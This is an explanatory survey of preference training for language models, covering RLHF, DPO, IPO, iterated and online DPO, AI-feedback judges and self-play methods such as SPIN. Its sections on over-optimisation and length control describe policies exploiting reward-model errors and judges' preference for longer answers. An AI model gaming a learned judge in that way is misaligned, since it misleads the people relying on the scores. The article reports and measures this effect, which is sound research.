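# Self-play and iterated on-policy preference training for language models, from RLHF to Nash-style methods

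## How language models learn from comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It writes a response by drawing one token after another, so it also defines a probability for every complete response y to a prompt x. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π(y|x). A model trained only on web text continues a prompt the way web text usually continues, which is often not what a person with a question wants. Preference training is the usual remedy. A judge compares two responses to the same prompt, and training favours the better one.

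The two responses in a comparison may come from a fixed dataset or from the model being trained. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts dozens of methods by this difference. Self-play and iterated on-policy methods use the model's own responses. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks between them, training moves the model towards the preferred answers, and the updated model writes the next batch. Some of these methods treat this process as a game between two versions of the model and look for its equilibrium. Most of the techniques come from two older methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

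### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method was developed outside language modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short clips of Atari games and simulated robots, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained agents to maximise it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to summarising Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to instructions of all kinds and produced InstructGPT, whose pipeline is the usual starting point for later work.

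That pipeline starts with imitation. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired labelers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. They then sampled between four and nine responses to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, and labelers ranked them. Ranking is efficient because an ordering of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. They used the rankings to train a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single score r(x,y). Finally, they optimised the policy against that score.

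Labelers supply choices and the reward model supplies scores, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted probability that a labeler prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With equal scores it is 50%, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73% and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference in points to predict who wins. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ( r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r) ), averaged over all pairs, where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Adding 10 to every score would leave this loss unchanged, so a reward of zero has no special meaning.

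The formula assumes that people almost never choose the lower-scored response when the gap in scores is large. Real labelers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. The formula also assumes that one score per response can express every preference, which rules out a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had not trained on with about 70% accuracy.

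If the policy simply maximised the score, it could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore charges for distance:

maximise over π: E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model that came out of the imitation step. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses sampled from π. A response whose log-probability has risen by 5 nats is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as it was under the reference, and β sets the penalty per nat. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL term discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

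Most of the optimisation uses one of two algorithms. One is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which samples responses from the current policy and raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage. The advantage is how much better or worse the outcome was than a second network, the value function, predicted. PPO also clips the ratio between the new and old token probabilities, so it can take several gradient steps on one batch of samples without changing the policy much.

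GRPO (group relative policy optimization) needs no value function. In the form used in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group average. If two of four answers to a mathematics problem are right and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5.

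Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the last two steps can be repeated by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy, fitting a new reward model, and training a new policy. They did little of this themselves, and most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

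### Direct preference optimization

RLHF takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for one 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, and the procedure must repeatedly sample from the policy while a separate reward model scores the samples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that under the Bradley–Terry model, training can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

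Their derivation starts from the penalised objective above. For a single prompt, write out the KL term and divide everything by −β. The maximisation becomes a minimisation of

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ]

with y drawn from π. Now define a new distribution, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the exact solution. At β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by e, about 2.7.

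As a recipe this is useless, because nobody can sum over all possible responses. The trick is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain β log Z(x), with the same value, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability that involves only the policy and the reference, and fitting it to labelled pairs gives the DPO loss:

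L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios for a pair are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, with β = 0.1, the margin (the whole expression inside σ) becomes 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1. This gives a predicted preference of 73% and a loss of about 0.31. The pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

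The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more probable. The same margin of 1 occurs if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 nats while the rejected one's falls by 15.

In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters (small by current standards), DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Its simplicity mattered more than its performance gains, because a training run now needed only a file of preference pairs and two copies of a model, one of them frozen.

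DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy in theory, but training on finite data can give different results. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider pairs in which one response always wins. The Bradley–Terry model can match a 100% preference only with an infinite score gap. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and its optimum gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty effectively disappears. Such pairs are common because, when a dataset has only one judgment per pair, a response that 80% of people would prefer can look like one that everyone prefers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because in practice its reward model underfits and never reaches infinite scores.

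Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2τ) )², where h = log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) )

The constant τ has the same role as β. The gap h now has a finite target, which is 5 nats at τ = 0.1. The gap in the pair above had reached 10 nats, so IPO would shrink it, while DPO would keep widening it. The difference also appears in a case that can be solved by hand, with two possible responses, a reference policy that gives each 50%, and a unanimous preference for the first. IPO's optimum gives the first response 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1, while DPO's gives it 100% in both cases. The paper's experiments use three or four abstract actions and no language model. They demonstrate the mechanism but not how much harm it would do in a real training run, where early stopping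 offers some protection.

Many other losses followed, each presented as an improvement. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared popular ones under a single training recipe on instruction following and mathematics. The choice of score inside the loss mattered less than whether the loss compares the better response directly with the worse one, as DPO and IPO do. This is a reason to look at the data before the formulas when explaining large differences between methods.

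### Over-optimisation

A reward model is an imperfect proxy for the preferences of the people who labelled its training pairs, and a policy trained hard against it will produce outputs that score well because of its errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarisers against one reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to rate the results. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

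Tracing whole curves with human labels would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans. They declared the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to be the truth, let it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxies on them. They then optimised against each proxy and watched the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score follows

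best-of-n sampling: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d)

with fitted constants a and b that differ between the two methods. Best-of-n sampling means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Under the first formula the true score rises, peaks at d = a/(2b), and declines from there, and the second has the same general shape. The best-of-n formula passed a real test: the researchers chose it from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results at n = 60,000.

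Several of Gao and colleagues' findings are relevant to any method that trains repeatedly against a learned judge. Training the proxy reward models on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The most surprising result was that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. It made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings, but it suggests setting a limit on KL divergence, since the penalty does not protect against a bad judge once the policy has moved.

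DPO also suffers from overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality. It found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent the decline in win rate.

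How much optimisation can a given dataset support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer with a law in two quantities, the number of comparisons M and the KL budget K. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

They proved upper and lower bounds of this form in a simplified model, where choosing a response means picking from a set of independent Gaussian scores using only pairwise comparisons. They then tested this form in a modern version of the gold-model experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The fit was close, with R² between 97% and 99%.

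Under this law, a KL budget much below log M wastes information in the comparisons, and one much above it risks over-optimisation. Because the achievable gain depends on the logarithm of M, raising it by 41% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million. But the proof assumes that whoever selects the pairs knows nothing yet about which responses are good. A loop that draws new pairs from an already improved model violates that assumption, so the bound does not automatically apply to it.

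### AlpacaEval 2.0 and length control

Most results for these methods are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for following open-ended instructions. The tested model answers a fixed set of prompts, and a language model from the GPT-4 family compares each answer with one by GPT-4-Turbo. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, so 50% means parity with GPT-4-Turbo. Because GPT-4-Turbo dates from late 2023, a high score no longer shows that a system is near the frontier, and the benchmark is useful mainly for comparing training methods applied to the same starting model.

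Raw win rates can mislead because judges tend to prefer longer answers, and a model can learn to write them. Stiennon and colleagues found this bias in early work on RLHF for text. When labelers edited a summary to improve it and also made it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. Differences in length explained about a third of their largest model's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

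AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for the effect of answer length on the judge. A regression estimates how much a difference in length affects the judge's choices, and the length-controlled rate is the win rate it predicts for answers of equal length. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the raw and length-controlled rates have correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with scores on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers.

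A single score can be inexact even when scores correlate highly across many models. Lanchantin and colleagues graded the same models with two judges. One DPO-trained version of their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a length-controlled win rate of 83.1% under GPT-4-Turbo and 60.1% under the later GPT-4o. The standard error on the first figure was one percentage point, so the gap between judges is much larger than chance would explain. Scores from papers that used different judges are therefore not comparable, even when both are labeled AlpacaEval 2.0.

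## Offline, on-policy and batched training

The DPO loss takes two responses to a prompt and a label for the better one, regardless of where the responses came from. A developer can use a public dataset of other models' answers, sample answers once from the model before training it, or keep sampling from the model during training. The model learns from very different text in each case. Papers use "online" and "on-policy" for several of these arrangements, which makes their results easy to misread.

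### Four choices that define a regime

The most important choice is how often to sample new responses from the model. Rosset and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Offline training uses a fixed dataset and never samples from the current policy. Purely on-policy training samples from the latest policy, updates it immediately on those samples and does not reuse them. Batched on-policy training, which lies between these two, samples a whole dataset from the policy, trains on it for one or more passes, and then samples the next dataset from the updated policy.

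Lanchantin and colleagues express the same choice as a number, s. Their system keeps one copy of the model for training and another for generating responses, and it copies the trained weights to the generator every s updates. At s = 1 the generator is always current, and training is fully online. At s = ∞ the generator keeps its initial weights throughout training, which they call offline. They call the settings in between (5, 10 and 100) semi-online. How often a given s refreshes the generator per pass through the data depends on the number of updates in a pass. In their instruction-following experiments, one pass over the 1,000 prompts took 32 updates, so s = 10 refreshed the generator about three times per pass, and s = 100 refreshed it about once every three passes. They found s = 100 too unstable there, though it worked on mathematics problems.

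The other three choices are who writes the responses, who labels them, and whether the reference policy stays fixed or moves. The last is easy to overlook because it changes only one term in the loss. *REBEL*'s version of iterated DPO and the training runs in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* both reset the reference to the latest model at the start of each round, as *REBEL* (2024) and *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) describe. The formula for the optimal policy shows what this does. If every round reached its exact optimum under the same reward, round t would give

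π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

and after T rounds

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( T · r(x,y)/β )

If the reference is reset to the latest model after each round, three rounds at β = 0.1 would end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.033, with a KL penalty one third as strong. With a fixed reference, every round has the same target, π_0 · exp(r/β), and further rounds can only bring the model closer to it. Real runs stop short of the exact optimum, but each reset still weakens the constraint that keeps the policy near the original model.

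The table lists common combinations.

| Regime | Who writes the responses | Updates before the writer changes | Usual judge | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on a public dataset | Other models | Never changes | People or a stronger model, beforehand | Starting model |
| Offline DPO on the model's own samples | Starting model | Never changes | Reward model, beforehand | Starting model |
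| Iterated DPO | Model at the start of the round | One or more passes over a large batch | Reward model | Often the previous round's model |
| Semi-online DPO | Recent copy of the model | About 5 to 100 | Reward model or answer checker | Fixed, or moved with the writer |
| Online DPO with AI feedback | Current model | 1 | Prompted language model | Starting model |
| RLHF with PPO | Current or very recent model | 1 to several | Reward model | Starting model |

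### One round of iterated DPO

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the current model writes four answers. A reward model gives them these scores:

- A, correct but very brief: 1.2
- B, correct but rambling: 0.4
- C, correct and clearly explained: 2.1
- D, which blames reflections from the ocean: −0.7

The usual rule pairs the best response with the worst, so C becomes the chosen response, D becomes the rejected one, and A and B go unused.

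Suppose the model gives C a log-probability of −62 nats and D one of −58, so D, the wrong answer, is about 55 times as probable as C, the good one. The reference is a frozen copy of the same model, so the loss starts at 0.69. After training on the pairs from all the prompts in the batch, C's log-probability has risen to −60 and D's has fallen to −70, which makes C about 22,000 times as probable as D. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 12) = 1.4, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 80% and a loss of 0.22.

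The updated model then answers the question four more times, and the new answers score 1.5, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.6. The next training pair uses the answer that scored 2.6 as the preferred one and the answer that scored 1.5 as the rejected one. Answer C, the best of the first round, would now rank third. If the reference model is also replaced with the updated model, the margin for the new pair starts again from zero.

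Reducing four scores to one pair discards information. The first pair had a gap of 2.8 and the second a gap of 1.1, but DPO treats them alike. *REBEL* instead fits the margin to the difference in reward, so the target margin for the first pair would be 2.8.

The pseudo-code in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) starts with offline DPO on an existing dataset, then samples eight responses per prompt from the resulting model. *LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also starts with offline DPO, using a pool of 264,000 pairs, then samples five responses per prompt. For mathematics problems with known answers, Lanchantin and colleagues pair a random correct response with a random incorrect one. If the responses to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect, no pair exists and the prompt contributes nothing to that step. GRPO has the same limitation, because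 every advantage in such a group is zero.

Prompts can also change between rounds. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* split 790,000 mathematics problems into parts and used about 160,000 per round, because training on all of them in one round makes it harder to keep the policy from drifting.

### Why a batch becomes stale

A batch is sampled from the model at the start of a round, and each update makes it less representative of the model being trained. Suppose that 20% of the model's answers contain a serious error when the round starts. With four samples per prompt, 59% of prompts have at least one such answer (1 − 0.8⁴), and the judge will normally rank it last. Halfway through the round, training has cut the error rate to 1%, so fresh samples would include a serious error for only 4% of prompts. But 59% of the pairs in the old batch still contain one, so much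 of the remaining training teaches the model to avoid mistakes it has almost stopped making. The batch has few comparisons between a good answer and a slightly better one, which the model now needs more.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this gradual shift from an initial one, which exists before training begins if another model wrote the dataset. Fine-tuning on the dataset's responses first can reduce the initial shift, but the gradual one still develops during training. To demonstrate the initial shift, the researchers showed that GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower log-probabilities to summaries written by the newer PaLM 2 S than to its own. This is unsurprising for two unrelated models, and the comparison does not measure how quickly a model drifts from its own samples.

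The effect of stale samples depends on the loss. PPO and GRPO estimate how a small change in the current policy would affect its expected reward, so samples from an older policy need a correction. PPO corrects for them with a clipped probability ratio for each token. Correcting for a whole response would be much noisier because the token ratios multiply. If every token in a 500-token answer became 1% more probable, the ratio for the full answer would be 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind PPO's token-level correction relies on advantages for individual tokens, whereas GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response. They therefore ran GRPO only at s = 1.

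DPO needs no such correction because its derivation holds for pairs from any source. Old batches are therefore valid training data, though they may not be informative about the answers the model writes now.

The reward model can also become stale. It learns from one set of responses, and the improved policy then produces responses unlike them. Sampling new responses from the policy does not solve this if the reward model stays fixed.

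### What "online" and "on-policy" mean in different papers

Guo and colleagues define training as on-policy when the responses come from the current policy. Online training, in their account, also needs a judge that gives feedback during training. The two usually occur together, but training can be online without being on-policy. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes generating new samples while training on earlier ones. Training is online because new feedback keeps arriving, but each response comes from a slightly older policy. Running both processes at once saves time because, when they alternate, each has to wait for the other.

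A fixed dataset sampled from the starting model is on-policy for exactly one update, because that update changes the policy. Iterated DPO is therefore off-policy for most of every round under Guo and colleagues' strict definition. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) nevertheless classes it as on-policy because the current model generates the responses for each round. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "batched on-policy" uses both terms loosely, especially as their data include answers from a teacher model. They keep the name because most of the data come from the model being trained.

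"Online" and "offline" are used loosely enough that nearly identical procedures can get opposite labels. Yu and colleagues describe sampling one batch from their model, ranking it and training on it as online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline baseline also samples from the starting model, labels the responses and trains on them without another synchronisation. An "offline" result may therefore come from training on a model's own answers in one paper and on a dataset written by other models in another, so the two papers' comparisons with "online" training measure different things.

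In all the methods above, the model being trained writes the answers and something else judges them. A model can do both jobs, but then the judge has to be the same size as the policy. Guo and colleagues prefer a separate judge because it can be larger and more capable than the model being trained.

### From weekly human labels to AI feedback

Early iterated preference training used human labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a weekly cycle that Anthropic's researchers adopted because their reward models were less reliable at high scores, where they had seen few examples. The researchers trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added those comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. They called this "iterated online RLHF", but noted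 that their use of "online" was unusual because each round trained a new model instead of continuing with the old one.

Because reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a policy gives, the researchers collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once. Answers from better policies were also harder for the reward model to judge. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of test comparisons from the earliest models, 70% from models that used rejection sampling (best-of-n), and 67% from the online models. Even so, when the total number of comparisons was the same, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on a mixture of early and later data to one trained only on early data.

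Meta adopted a similar cycle for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators supplied more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new version, Meta gathered comparisons of the latest models' responses, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on.

Early versions of Llama 2-Chat used rejection sampling and were fine-tuned on the selected answers. Later, Meta added PPO after that step. Up to V3, each version learned only from the samples of the one before it, and V3 became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta reports that adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but the paper gives no figures. Only the largest model (70 billion parameters) learned from its own samples during rejection sampling. The smaller models trained on the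 large model's answers, so they learned from their own samples only during PPO.

DPO made the loop cheaper to run. Guo and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues (2023) with a version called Iterative DPO, in which a reward model labels responses from the current policy. Xiong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues developed the framework further in 2024. *PILAF* (2025) summarises the procedure as generating a large dataset with the current model at the start of each iteration, collecting preference labels for the responses, and training the model on them. The reward model replaced weekly human comparisons of new answers, but it had to score new responses after being trained on old ones.

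Guo and colleagues replaced the reward model with a prompted language model and shortened the round to a single update. Their method, online AI feedback (OAIF), repeats four steps:

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask a language model which is better, once in each order, and average the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position.
3. Compute the DPO loss on the resulting pair, or use another pairwise loss such as IPO.
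4. Update the policy and sample again.

Changing the model's weights changes both the loss on a given pair and which pairs the model will sample. As a simplification, OAIF treats the sampled answers and their labels as constants, so its updates account only for the change in loss on the pairs already sampled.

In most of the experiments, the policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model and the judge was a much larger one. Changing the judge's instructions was enough to change the policy's behaviour. The policy's answers averaged about 120 tokens when the judge was told to prefer helpful answers, about 90 when it was told to prefer short ones, and about 40 when it was told to prefer very short ones. Human ratings of quality, on a five-point scale, fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, but stayed slightly above the starting model's 3.19. Making the same change with a reward model would have required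 new labels and retraining.

Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a fixed reward model instead of the prompted judge, and it won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the OAIF version. They attribute this to the reward model, which became outdated as the policy changed. That is plausible, but the two judges differed in more than the age of their training data, so the test does not isolate the effect of an outdated reward model.

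Sampling at every update requires many comparisons. Guo and colleagues saw visible changes in behaviour after about 2,000 updates, or about 256,000 labelled pairs at 128 prompts per update. They note that this is far more than one person could provide to personalise a model. A language model can label that many pairs, but the system still has to generate the responses.

### Preference pairs and GRPO in developers' pipelines

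DPO spread quickly among developers who published their methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron-4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant. These models all date from 2023 or 2024, so the list shows how DPO became established but is weak evidence about the newest systems. It also mixes offline and on-policy training, since a model counts as a DPO user whether the responses in its preference pairs came from other models or from itself.

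Reinforcement learning advanced fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a model that reasons at length before answering, was trained with GRPO at scale on such tasks. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, its developers also applied reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, where preference pairs had been most common. Tülu 3 combined DPO for preferences with online reinforcement learning for problems with checkable answers.

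Lambert writes that developers of leading models still use DPO-type methods extensively because they are simple and allow quick experiments with data, even though reinforcement learning did slightly better in several comparisons. He expects developers to return to reinforcement learning for preference training, since training reasoning models already gives them a reason to invest in the infrastructure.

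Online training has to run a text generator alongside the trainer. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 more for generation in most runs. Once a developer has such a system, switching from DPO to GRPO mostly means changing the loss. DPO still has a smaller advantage in memory use, since each training step needs only two responses per prompt, while GRPO usually needs a larger group. DPO can also learn from responses generated by a version of the model several updates old, which lets generation run in parallel. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online and semi-online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, so the move towards GRPO does not by itself show that preference pairs are a worse training signal.

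## Where the labels come from when the model writes the answers

Sampling answers from a model is easy, but a preference pair also needs a label, which so far has come from outside the model. Two methods published in January 2024 need no new outside labels. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) assumes that an answer from an existing dataset is always better than the model's own. Self-rewarding training has the model grade its own answers.

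### SPIN: the dataset's answer always wins

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model already fine-tuned on a dataset of prompts and good answers. In each round, the model answers the same prompts again. The dataset's answer becomes the chosen response and the model's answer the rejected one, and the loss is

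L_SPIN = −log σ( β log( π(y_d|x) / π_t(y_d|x) ) − β log( π(y_m|x) / π_t(y_m|x) ) )

Here π_t is the model at the start of the round, y_d is the dataset's answer, and y_m is a sample from π_t. The loss is the DPO loss with the reference model reset every round. The preference label depends only on which answer came from the dataset and which came from the model, so nobody compares the two.

One of the paper's examples concerns how commuters travel in Southampton. The starting model answered with precise, probably invented figures, including 55% by car and 23% by public transport. The dataset's answer began by saying that no current data was available and then named buses as the traditional choice. After one round, the model's answer also began with a disclaimer and gave no percentages.

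Chen and colleagues describe the method as a game between two versions of the model. The new version scores answers and should give higher scores to the dataset's answers than to answers written by the old version. The policy that writes the next answers should then score highly without moving far from π_t. If π is the best such policy, the scores equal β log( π/π_t ) plus a constant that cancels within a pair, as in the derivation of DPO. One network can therefore both score answers and write the next ones, and minimising L_SPIN trains it to do both.

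### Why SPIN stops at the data

If the model already produces every answer with the same probability as the source of the dataset, y_d and y_m are two draws from one distribution, and the margin inside σ averages zero for any new policy. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss is then at least its value at a margin of zero, which is log 2. An unchanged model already has exactly that loss on every pair, so no update can lower the average loss. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the model differs from the data, there is some β for which the current model does not minimise the loss.

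They also work out where an exact round of training would end:

π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · ( p_data(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^(1/β)

In an example with two possible answers to a prompt, the data gives the first answer 80% probability and the model starts at 20%. At β = 1, the model reaches 80% in one round. At β = 2, it moves to 50%, then 67%, and gradually approaches 80%. At β = 0.5, it overshoots to 98%, returns to 20% in the next round, and keeps alternating between the two.

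Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that training converges steadily when β is at least 1, with the KL divergence from the data to the model falling each round to at most (1 − 1/β) times its previous value. DPO-type training often uses much smaller values of β, such as 0.1. Real runs stop well short of each round's exact optimum, which probably prevents wild swings at these smaller values but also means that the proof, which assumes the exact optimum, doesn't apply to those runs.

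Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has the same target as SPIN, because with enough data, maximising the probability of the dataset's answers also leads to the distribution they came from. SPIN raises the probability of those answers too, but it also lowers the probability of the answers the model currently writes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits performance. They describe that target as human, but their dataset came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models, so the limit in these experiments was another language model's performance.

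### SPIN's results, then and since

The original experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral-7B and 50,000 UltraChat prompts. Over four rounds, its average on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1.04. Training longer on the first batch helped less than sampling a second one. By the second round, the model also scored higher than the same starting model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

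Later comparisons are less favorable to SPIN. Li and colleagues ran three rounds of it on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples. SPIN averaged 64.8, 64.5 and 73.4 across their four main benchmarks, compared with 64.9, 64.3 and 73.3 for plain supervised fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, SPIN did better by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.2 for Mistral-7B. These gains are small for a method that repeatedly generates and trains on 50,000 answers.

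The labelling rule may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues point out that a dataset answer can be no better than the model's own, or partly worse. This is likely to happen more often when a 2025 model such as Qwen3 trains on answers that an older model wrote in 2023. When the dataset answer is worse, the loss still favours it.

Their theoretical contribution is to identify SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, a technique better known from robotics. A reward learner looks for a score that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner then changes its behaviour to raise that score. With a linear loss, the problem is

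max over r, min over π: E_data[ r(x,y) ] − E_π[ r(x,y) ] − ψ(r)

where ψ is a penalty that restricts the reward r. The choice of loss and penalty determines which distance from the expert the procedure reduces. For SPIN's logistic loss it is the KL divergence. For a linear loss it is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

This makes explicit that a model trained by imitation cannot surpass what it imitates, however many rounds it runs. Li and colleagues apply the same argument to iterated DPO, where the target is the policy implied by the judge's preferences, so replacing the dataset with a fixed judge changes the limit but does not remove it. They also give an upper bound on the game's distance from equilibrium after K rounds. The bound falls as 1/√K, but it holds only for a linear loss and for the average of the policies from all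 rounds. It does not cover the final model, which is the one people normally use.

SPIN's loss does not limit the size of the implicit reward β log(π/π_t). In Li and colleagues' runs, SPIN's gradient norm started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001. Their alternative, SPIF, uses a squared loss that pulls this reward towards +0.5 for dataset answers and −0.5 for the model's answers. SPIF raised Qwen3-4B's average score to 66.7 after three rounds. In a six-round run, the gains levelled off after the third round.

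### T-SPIN

In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran SPIN for five rounds on the same model as Chen and colleagues. The average score over ten tasks was 38.56 before training and 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92 and 40.62 after successive rounds. They offer two explanations for why the score did not rise steadily.

If the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the margin is zero for every possible policy, so the pair provides no training signal. Exact matches must be rare for long answers, though. A more common problem is probably that the two sources become hard to tell apart, so which answer is labelled the winner is close to random. A large model can still lower its training loss by memorising which answer won each pair. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns the average loss over unlimited data.

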